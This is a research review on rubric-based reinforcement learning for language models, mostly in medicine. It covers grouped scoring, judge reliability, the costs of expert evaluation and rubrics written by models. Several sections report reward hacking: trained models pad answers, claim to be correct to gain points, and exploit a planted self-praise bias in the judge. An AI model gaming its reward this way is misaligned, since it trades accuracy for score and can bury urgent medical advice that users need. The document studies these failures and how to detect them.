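Training on a rubric with no criterion for dosage doesn't reward a model for getting doses right, and it may reward the model for adding advice nobody asked for. Two studies from 2026 found that training on rubrics raised medical models' rubric scores while their answers got worse by other measures. In one of these studies, the average score across seven benchmarks also rose.

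### From a rubric score to a training signal

These studies use the rubric score as the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group, usually eight or sixteen answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Only score differences within a group matter, so the model learns nothing from the rubric when all the answers in a group get the same score. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups after 600 steps. Some answers in that study gained points just by claiming to be correct.

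### How easy points can replace a vital one

The reward is usually a weighted sum, like a HealthBench score. Decision theorists call this kind of rule compensatory because a strong result on one criterion can offset a weak one on another (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, 2025). This is a problem when one criterion matters far more than the rest.

Suppose a developer adds five criteria to the doctor's rubric for the man with the tight chest. Each is worth 2 points and rewards background, such as what causes reflux and why he should give up smoking. The rubric now has 30 points available. Answer A tells him to call an ambulance but includes none of the background. A new Answer C includes all of it, says he could be having a heart attack and advises him not to drive, but tells him to see his doctor tomorrow.

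| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him at the start to call an emergency number | +10 | met | not met |
| Says that this could be a heart attack | +5 | met | met |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +3 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| Suggests waiting to see whether an antacid works | −6 | not met | not met |
| Five background criteria | +10 in all | not met | met |
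| Score with a weighted sum | | 17 / 30 = 0.57 | 20 / 30 = 0.67 |
| Score with the vital criteria grouped | | 23 / 36 = 0.64 | 15 / 36 = 0.42 |

With the weighted sum, Answer C scores higher, so GRPO would teach the model to write more answers like it.

The last row uses a rule from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which proposes a method named ProRubric. It puts related criteria into groups, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it complies with every criterion in the group:

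$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Complying with a penalty criterion means avoiding the bad behaviour. $W_k$ is the sum of the weights in group *k*, ignoring minus signs. In the example, one group contains the emergency call, the possible heart attack and the antacid penalty, which together have a weight of 21. Answer A earns all of it and Answer C earns none.

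Grouping also changes how much the model gains from improving on each criterion. Suppose the model recommends an ambulance in only 10% of its answers, but meets each of the group's other two criteria 90% of the time, independently. With the weighted sum, recommending an ambulance in one more answer out of a hundred raises the average score by 0.33 points out of 100, and mentioning a heart attack in one more raises it by 0.17. With grouping, the gains are 0.47 and 0.05, so the model gains much more from improving on the criterion it usually fails than on one it usually meets.

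But a badly chosen group can make the scoring worse. If the driving advice were added to the vital group, Answer A would drop to 0.06 and Answer C would lead with 0.33, even though a man who calls an ambulance doesn't need to drive. Scores are also still added across groups, so with ten background criteria instead of five, Answer C would lead again, by 0.54 to 0.50.

Some benchmarks go further and let nothing offset a vital failure. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, gives a task zero if the answer fails any mandatory criterion, because a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it reads. *DeliverBench* (2026) gives its "fatal" criteria no points and checks them separately from the weighted score. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule when training models to answer questions about images.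 The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than a reward based only on checking final answers, but it changed several things at once, so the rule may not account for the whole gain.

### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. GPT-OSS-120B graded the model's answers during training. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

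The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the ratings on the medical prompts and on HealthBench changed after training.

| Quality | Medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
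| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of the points reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depend on being correct or leaving something out. On the medical prompts, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose with it. HealthBench has more penalties, with 22.5% of its weight on correctness or avoidance, and the decline there was much smaller. That fits the explanation, but the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways.

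The judges without a rubric were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which probably explains some of the 78.4%. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, though models made these ratings too, and each setting had only one training run.

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how often the training judge gave new credit for a criterion that all three stronger models marked as unmet. Over the medical run, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge. The 85.8% and 78.4% come from the GPT-OSS-120B run, so more accurate grading didn't prevent the decline.

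### A higher average and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a larger conflict, and this time a whole suite of benchmarks failed to reveal it. The study trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary weighted-sum rubrics in medicine, science, dialogue and writing. It tested the model on seven benchmarks and on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training. These held-out criteria test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Scores for the trained model are averages over three training runs.

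| Test | Untrained | Ordinary rubric training | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 49.2 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 27.9 | 35.0 | 37.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 12.9 | 17.3 | 18.6 |
| HealthBench, question-specific criteria | 26.1 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| MedQA (medical exam) | 65.2 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.1 | 44.7 | 43.9 |
| ResearchQA | 51.8 | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Average of the seven | 39.2 | 45.6 | 46.9 |
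| Held-out physician criteria | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training raised six of the seven scores, including HealthBench, but the score on the held-out criteria fell by more than half. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, and its held-out score fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model with ordinary rubric training replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the emergency referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both, though 5,277 characters is still a lot for a worried parent to read.

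The rise in the average score from 39.2 to 45.6 combines results from four models, each trained for one field and tested only on that field's benchmarks. It shows that the training method tends to raise scores in the field it targets. It isn't evidence that a medical model kept its ability to write, or that training in one field helped in another. A developer who wants one assistant for everything would need to run all seven tests on the same model.

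In the study, only the imitation baseline's scores rose across the suite while its answers got worse. This baseline was a single model trained on good sample answers from all four fields, and its average score rose from 39.2 to 45.0. It also scored 66.3 on the held-out physician criteria, the study's best result for a model of this size, but lost more than 5 points on both MedQA and GPQA Diamond.

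Gains in other training studies may also hide a loss like this one. For example, Shen and colleagues measured their gains on HealthBench Hard with weighted-sum scores, which can't rule out such a loss.

### Is adding up the criteria to blame?

The medical model's answers were about four times as long after ordinary training, so length is an obvious possible explanation. The study tested this and several other explanations by changing one thing at a time. The table gives scores for Qwen3-4B in medicine. The question-specific scores differ slightly from those above because they come from a different subset of HealthBench.

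| Training | Held-out criteria | Question-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary rubrics | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Ordinary, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary, plus one criterion on relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 |
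| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed the held-out score. A length adjustment like HealthBench Professional's might therefore reveal the problem without fixing it. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either.

The training data alone don't explain the problem, since the imitation model learned from sample answers in the same collection and improved on the held-out criteria. The study also tried a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A strong penalty brought the held-out score back to 49.3, but mostly because it kept the model from learning much.

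Changing how the criteria combine did recover some of the 28.1 points lost. Grouping them without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points. ProRubric, which also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that voids it, recovered 10.8. Strict all-or-nothing scoring may not be the important part, because letting the judge read the whole checklist and give one mark worked just as well, as did a version of ProRubric with partial credit. In all of these methods, no criterion earns points entirely by itself.

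Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to rubrics that omit important faults, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the criterion scores. The latter paper's results support both explanations. Adding one criterion, that answers should stay on the question and suit the user, recovered 8.2 points with the ordinary sum, nearly as much as grouping did. The comparison somewhat favours this criterion because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test. Combining it with ProRubric worked better than either alone, but still left the model 11 points below where it started.

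Part of the remaining loss comes from summing across groups, as in the example with ten background criteria. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

Grouping also conflicts with the usual advice, repeated in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), against combining requirements in one criterion. Judges handle such criteria badly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, 36% of the cases where training judges wrongly gave credit involved answers that met only part of a criterion. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group, which makes the same mistake more likely. Judging each criterion separately and then combining the verdicts would probably be safer, but the study didn't test this.

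### How far to trust the held-out score

Physicians wrote the held-out criteria, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers against them. Its macro F1 against physicians' verdicts was 0.62, lower than the average physician's (0.65) and that of GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard grader. The fall from 54.1 to 26.0 is therefore a model's estimate that no clinician confirmed on these answers.

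The size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. All three judges scored the trained model below the untrained one, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The small loss with Doubao-lite suggests that researchers may underestimate the loss if they check their training with a judge from the same family as the one they trained on.

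### Medicine fell, writing rose

The damage varied greatly between fields. To compare them, the study scored 200 answers per field on four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and includes only useful material. Two judges, working without a rubric, also chose between answers from the trained and untrained models. The table shows the results of ordinary rubric training.

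| Field | Change on the general criteria | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Writing improved on every measure, so a team that tried this training only on writing would have had no reason to expect trouble in medicine. This is a good reason to include a high-stakes test in any suite. But such a test can miss the problem if it is scored the wrong way. The medical model's HealthBench score on question-specific criteria went up, and the damage appeared only on the held-out criteria and in the comparison without a rubric.

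An experiment on the untrained model gave some warning. The study edited the model's answers and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100. In medicine, naming a checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. A paraphrase with no change in meaning added 1.1 points, so the effect of deleting the key advice was about as small as the noise. Naming an item added 2.4 points in dialogue and had no clear effect in writing or science.

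That doesn't fully explain the pattern. Science answers still got worse on the general criteria, apparently because the rubrics rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for. The writing rubrics rewarded extra material too, yet writing answers improved, and the study doesn't explain why. The difference between fields may not be due to subject, because the fields also had different kinds of rubrics, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and roughly 30 in the others.

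The two judges' opposite verdicts on science show the weakness of comparing answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave the extra completeness more weight than the added length, and GPT-5.6 Luna didn't. When such judges disagree this much, researchers need human readers to decide which answers are better.

### Detecting the problem during training

A second judge can detect some of these failures early. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to HealthBench Hard. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%.

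A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain curves that move in opposite directions. The stronger judge costs about twenty times as much per word, so researchers use it for occasional checks rather than every practice answer.

Yang and colleagues also tried to slow the decline by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model couldn't keep relying on the same easy criterion. All answers in a group were graded on the same reduced rubric to keep the comparison fair. Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1%, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in a parallel science experiment. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none.

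Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping duplicates as a block raises that to 50%, and in these experiments it further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Dropout hardly changed the best score in the medical run, 31.5% compared with 31.2%. A team that watched the second judge's scores and stopped training near step 240 would have got almost the same result without dropout. Nearly all the comparisons also rest on single training runs.

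A second judge using the same rubric can detect credit that the first judge gave wrongly, but not faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Scoring each quality separately, such as conciseness, can reveal some of these faults. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on everyday chat and found that its total rubric score kept rising while its score on conciseness criteria fell. Its Arena-Hard v2 win rate peaked at 70.8% and averaged 67.4% late in training. Giving each quality equal influence on the reward, however many criteria it had, raised the late average to 72.5%. General ability can therefore also decline while rubric scores rise, and a general benchmark can sometimes detect the decline.

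In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases, such as a bonus for self-praise in answers. They tracked the score with and without the bias to see when the model began to exploit it. This happened in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. Models started exploiting a bias sooner when the behaviour it rewarded already tended to occur in good answers.

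The self-praise bonus did the most damage. A model trained with it on instruction-following tasks scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without any added bias. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, with 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge happened to reward the same habits. On WritingBench, the score fell from 4.4 to 3.9, so the choice of general benchmark affected whether the damage showed up in the scores.

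They also built an AI agent that looks for such exploitation in training logs, without access to the unbiased scores. Over the six runs, its estimate of when the problem began was off by 20 steps on average. But each run had only one planted bias, whereas real judges have several at once. An agent that looks for odd habits in the answers may have more trouble with a medical model whose advice is sensible but doesn't appear until the second page.

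## How should a limited budget be split between expert and general evaluation?

A medical model's scores can rise while its advice gets worse, and most of the checks that would catch this need experts' time. That time is usually the main cost of a paired suite. It limits how many specialist questions the suite can have, how often researchers can replace them, and how well they can check the judge.

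### What expert time costs

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for systems that search the web and write long reports. Its 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours to produce, about 28 hours per prompt, or 65 minutes per criterion. One person drafted each prompt and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the result. No language model wrote any of the criteria.

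Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong scientific or technical background who is good at designing tasks, so the people who worked those hours weren't specialists. Their topics also include consumer research and creative writing, so a general benchmark can cost as much as a specialist one if people write a rubric for every prompt. General benchmarks are usually cheaper because language models write their criteria, or because they have no criteria for individual prompts.

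Specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason benchmarks like ProfBench stay small. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a benchmark covering many academic disciplines, paid 38 experts $48,700 to annotate and clean its data. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours grading answers to 30 legal tasks. At $1,000 an hour for lawyers from large firms and $125 for the rest, the grading time alone was worth about $48,500, or $16 per judgment.

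The lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score an answer with a rubric, but only 1.9 minutes to choose the better of two answers. Choosing also seemed more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 67% of the time. That answer got the higher rubric score only 54% of the time, with ties counted as half.

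Answer length may explain part of the lawyers' advantage. In a follow-up that reversed which answer was longer, about two-thirds of their advantage over chance was associated with length. If that held for all the comparisons, removing the length effect would leave the lawyers at about 56%, hardly better than the rubrics. That adjustment could be too large, since longer legal answers may really be better. Comparisons are a cheap way to check whether a new model is better overall, but they don't show which legal points it missed.

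### What a judge costs

Automated grading costs far less. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, grading with language models cost between 0.56 and 3.84 dollars per thousand HealthBench verdicts. At those rates, grading one model on the whole benchmark, which takes roughly 50,000 verdicts, would cost between 28 and 192 dollars. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) uses earlier estimates of 24 dollars per model for AlpacaEval and 25 for Arena-Hard. The cost of automated grading is therefore rarely a reason to drop either the expert or the general benchmark.

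Long reports and complex tasks cost more to evaluate. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research reports, grading 2,304 reports with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $629. People checked the judges on only 12 reports, but that involved 3,695 report-criterion pairs, each needing labels from two people. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts a full run of PaperBench, in which AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, at about $9,500, of which grading accounts for only $1,320.

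A cheap judge can agree with experts about as well as an expensive one. On PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.603 between experts and o4-mini, and 0.605 between experts and GPT-4.1, so they chose o4-mini because it cost less.

Both judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but that doesn't make experts unnecessary. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) considers a design in which the judge grades every answer and experts grade a random share *p*, which researchers use to correct the judge's average error. If the judge costs $c_g$ per grading and an expert $c_h$, the share that gives the most precise result for the money is

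$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}}$$

Here *V* is the variance of the experts' verdicts and *M* is the judge's mean squared error against those verdicts. If *M* is at least as large as *V*, or the formula gives more than 1, experts should grade everything.

Suppose experts pass half the answers, a judge disagrees with them on 20% of the answers, and an expert grade costs a thousand times as much as a judge's. Then *V* is 0.25, *M* is 0.20, and experts should grade about 6% of the answers. This costs only about 17% less than using experts alone for the same precision, because the suite needs many more answers.

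On HealthBench's consensus criteria, using the judge's raw verdicts saves nothing, because a judge that disagrees with physicians 22% of the time has an *M* of 0.22, while *V* is only 0.18. This applies when researchers want an unbiased estimate of what physicians would say. If they only want to compare two models, and the judge is equally biased towards both, the judge is much more useful.

### More cases or more graders?

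The HealthBench disagreement data also show how to divide a fixed number of expert gradings. A case is one answer paired with one criterion. If physicians would pass a case with probability *p*, two of them disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of one physician's verdict is half that. Borgohain and Mariathas found an average pairwise disagreement of 0.22, so the variance due to graders is about 0.11. Since 77% of verdicts are positive, the total variance is about 0.18, which leaves 0.07 for differences between cases.

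With *n* cases and *m* graders for each, the standard error of the average pass rate is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{nm}}$$

If a team can afford 1,000 gradings, having one grader on each of 1,000 cases gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for two graders on each of 500 cases. Adding a second grader to a case reduces only the error due to graders, while adding a new case also reduces the error due to the choice of cases. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found, by resampling human ratings, that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

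This assumes that cases are free. If writing a case costs *C* and grading it once costs *g*, the best number of graders is

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{C}{g}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}}$$

For a case that costs as much to write as ten gradings, this is √(10 × 0.11 / 0.07), or about 4. The table shows what a team could do with a budget worth 11,000 gradings.

| Graders per case | Cases | Standard error (points) |
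|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 917 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 786 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 611 | 1.17 |

Two graders achieve most of the possible gain, so a team doesn't need to know the exact costs. Reusing cases across models has a larger effect on the best number of graders. If physicians grade 20 models on the same cases, the cost of writing a case, split across the models, falls to half the cost of one grading, and the best number of graders is about one.

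The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but many HealthBench cases share a conversation or a criterion, so the real errors would be larger. It also assumes many different graders. Physicians' consistent harshness or leniency explains only 2.4% of the variance, but if one physician grades everything, it doesn't average out and would by itself add a standard error of 6.6 points. Splitting the work among ten physicians would reduce this to 2.1 points. Having the same physicians grade both models in a comparison would remove most of this error.

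Finally, the calculation assumes the goal is to estimate an average. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that collecting more ratings per item can be more efficient when the measure is sensitive to how ratings are distributed. This would apply to a team that wants to know whether doctors disagree about a piece of advice.

### Dividing money between the two halves

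A similar rule applies to the split between expert and general cases. The sum of the two scores' error variances is smallest when spending on each type of case is proportional to $\sigma_i\sqrt{c_i}$, where $c_i$ is the cost of one case of type $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of scores across cases of that type.

For example, suppose an expert case takes 28 hours at $125 an hour, or $3,500, and a general case, with a real user's prompt and a rubric that a person only has to check, costs $35. If scores vary equally in both halves, the team should spend ten times as much on the expert half, even though it will get only a tenth as many cases. With $77,000, it could write 20 expert cases and 200 general ones. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard errors are 6.7 points for the expert half and 2.1 for the general half. An equal split would buy 11 expert cases and 1,100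 general ones, with standard errors of 9.0 and 0.9 points.

An error of 6.7 points would still hide most of the training gains in recent studies. A small team would therefore be better off using public benchmarks for both halves and spending its money on expert grading. At the lawyers' median pace, $77,000 would pay for nearly 8,000 rubric gradings, enough to check whether the judge is wrong about the kinds of answer that matter most. A developer that tests a new model every few weeks has more reason to write its own expert cases, because it can reuse them.

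### Leaked and saturated questions

Public benchmarks lose value as developers train on them. Sharma and colleagues released all their prompts, rubrics and code, which lets others check the benchmark but also lets developers train on it, deliberately or by accident. *Rubricon*, for example, describes training a model on 1,204 of HealthBench's public prompts and testing it on 500 others.

Keeping the test prompts separate from the training prompts prevents the model from memorising the answers, but both sets still contain the same kinds of conversation. A gain on the 500 test prompts therefore isn't evidence of out-of-domain transfer. The problem is worse if developers train on the physicians' criteria, because the model can learn what those particular physicians reward.

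Keeping questions private avoids leaks into training data, but outsiders can't inspect them. BigLaw Bench, a set of 100 legal tasks from the company Harvey, was private until Yang and colleagues published 30 of the tasks for *JudgmentBench*. Those 30 can now leak into training data, but the other 70 can still serve as a check. Publishing old questions and holding back new ones seems a reasonable compromise. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 AI agent benchmarks in which 7 had no held-out questions and only 5 had suitable ones.

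Questions also stop being useful when every good model answers them well. Suppose two models both meet 80 of 100 equally weighted criteria every time. A gap of 10 percentage points on the other 20 criteria shrinks to 2 in the overall score, and most of the grading budget goes to criteria that don't distinguish the models.

Replacing questions costs far more for an expert benchmark than for a general one. Replacing a fifth of ResearchRubrics each year would take about 560 hours, whereas a general benchmark such as WildBench can draw new prompts from user logs and have models draft the checklists. A team that spends its whole expert budget at launch will have no money left to replace expert questions that leak or become too easy.

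Running fewer questions can save money for such replacements. Hugging Face cites evidence that ordinary benchmarks can often rank models nearly the same way with 100 to 200 times less computation, though agent benchmarks allow only a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. A small general subset is therefore enough to roughly compare many training checkpoints. But a subset that preserves the ranking may omit the few prompts that would reveal a lost ability, so the final model needs the full test.

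### Can a model write the specialist rubric?

Having models write the rubrics would remove much of the cost. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* describes a system that searches trusted medical websites, breaks the results into separate facts and identifies what the user needs. It then drafts a rubric and checks it for gaps. This takes six calls to a language model and about 43 seconds per question.

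On 254 HealthBench conversations, the system's rubrics covered 50.2% of the requirements in the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote in one step covered 40.8%, and a generic rubric covered 4.2%. Only 29% of the requirements in the system's rubrics had a counterpart in the physicians' rubrics. Some of the others may be sensible additions, but clinicians didn't check them. Removing the step that works out the user's needs lowered coverage by 14.6 points, while removing the step that separates the facts lowered it by only 0.4. Deciding what matters to a particular patient may be the hard part, and it is also what experts contribute most.

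The same study used rubrics to improve answers from a small model and then scored the results against the physicians' criteria. With no rubric, the model's own criticism raised its score by 5.5 points. The retrieval system's rubrics raised it by 9.2 points and the physicians' rubrics by 15.2. The retrieval system's rubrics therefore provided a little under 40% of the physicians' rubrics' extra benefit over self-criticism alone.

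*Rubricon* compares several rubric generators by how closely their rankings of eight models' answers match those from expert rubrics. The table shows average rank correlations. ACE covers everyday tasks such as shopping and cooking.

| Generator | HealthBench | PRBench | ProfBench | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | 0.388 | 0.516 | 0.424 | 0.385 |
| RRD | 0.365 | 0.497 | 0.394 | 0.316 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.202 | 0.276 |

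OpenRubrics, which tends to write universal principles, did best on everyday tasks and worst on law and finance. It used a much smaller model and saw only the prompt, so the comparison isn't a fair test of its approach. Rubricon and RRD also received experts' reasoning for PRBench and physicians' sample answers for HealthBench, which a team writing new questions would have to pay for. Even with that help, the correlations are modest. Rubricon recommends that experts review every generated rubric, though Handshake AI, which built it, supplies data to AI developers and may benefit from that advice.

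Models generally seem to write better rubrics when they start from human work. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method recovered 53.8% of the criteria people had written, probably because it began with broad criteria that people had chosen. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that giving a model expert rubrics for similar questions made the model's rubrics more like the experts', but models still missed detailed clinical criteria.

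Generated rubrics can also reverse a verdict. In one *RubricBench* example, the task wasn't feasible as requested, and the human rubric required the answer to say so. The generated rubric checked for things such as particular software libraries, so a misleading answer passed and an honest one failed.

*RubricHub* (2026) combines rubrics from several models and then makes the criteria harder. In its training experiments, rubrics with only positive weights produced higher HealthBench scores than rubrics with penalties. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on RubricHub's rubrics and found that its answers became longer and less accurate, so the higher scores aren't a good reason to drop penalties.

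### Better by one rubric, better by the other?

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested generated rubrics more directly in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. If a generated rubric is a good substitute for an expert one, changing an answer to satisfy the generated rubric should also improve its score on the expert rubric.

They took 105 HealthBench questions, excluding those in HealthBench Hard, and had GPT-5.6 Terra answer them. Three models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5, wrote a rubric for each question. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited each answer to pass or fail every criterion in one rubric, with as few changes as possible, and a judge scored the edited answer on the other rubric. For edits meant to improve an answer, the measure is

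$$Q^+=\frac{\text{criteria passed after the edit}-\text{criteria passed before}}{\text{criteria failed before}}$$

If an answer meets six of ten expert criteria before an edit and seven after, $Q^+$ is 1/4. For harmful edits, the measure is the net share of previously passed criteria that the answer now fails.

| Edit | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail the generated rubric | Expert rubric loses 55–70% of passed criteria |
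| Fail the expert rubric | Generated rubric loses 40–65% of passed criteria |
| Pass the generated rubric | Expert rubric gains 11% of failed criteria with Opus 5's rubrics, no clear gain with the others |
| Pass the expert rubric | Clear gain only on Qwen's rubrics |

Generated rubrics could therefore detect that an answer had become much worse, but meeting all their criteria did little to satisfy the physicians. The standard comparisons didn't reveal this difference, and all three generators looked moderately good on them.

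Part of the difference probably comes from the size of the edits. Answers edited to fail the generated rubrics shrank to 42% of their original length on average, and almost any rubric would penalize losing that much content. But a similar pattern appeared when Skalnes and colleagues changed one criterion at a time, which shortened answers by only about 8%. Editing an answer to meet a generated criterion it had failed improved no expert criterion in 82% to 87% of cases. Editing an answer to fail a generated criterion it had met did no harm on the expert rubric in 47% to 57% of cases. The pattern also held for most other models' answers, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6's or Grok 4.20's.

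The expert rubrics are also imperfect. They scored a physician's answer higher than a deliberately poor one only about 60% of the time. An edit that fails to satisfy them may still have improved the answer, and clinicians would have to compare the two versions to find out.

For a team with little money, generated rubrics are most useful for detecting large drops in performance in specialist fields that it can't afford to test with experts. They are much weaker evidence that a model has improved, and they could easily miss a single wrong dose. When experts have time to correct a model's draft, as Qi and colleagues recommend, they could concentrate on what the best current answers still get wrong, since generated and expert rubrics differ most there.

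## Do benchmark scores predict performance in real work and with real users?

Even with the best expert rubric, a benchmark grades written answers to prompts prepared in advance. In practice, a model may have to work out what the task requires, or answer a user asking about their health who leaves out the most important symptom. A few studies have tested models under these conditions, with mixed results.

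### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

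*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) uses rubrics too, but they list what Epoch's staff would require of a colleague's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the AI.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff graded the work by hand, and no model met the employee standard on any task. The table compares the leading models' work scores with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The November index score comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

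| Model | Round | Capabilities Index | Rubric items met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82 |

The two November models are roughly tied on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's work. OpenAI's model also seems to have gained about five points on the index since October without getting better at the work. The comparison with October is rough, because Epoch can change the tasks between rounds. It has already dropped a basic chart task that Fable 5.1 usually completed acceptably on the first try.

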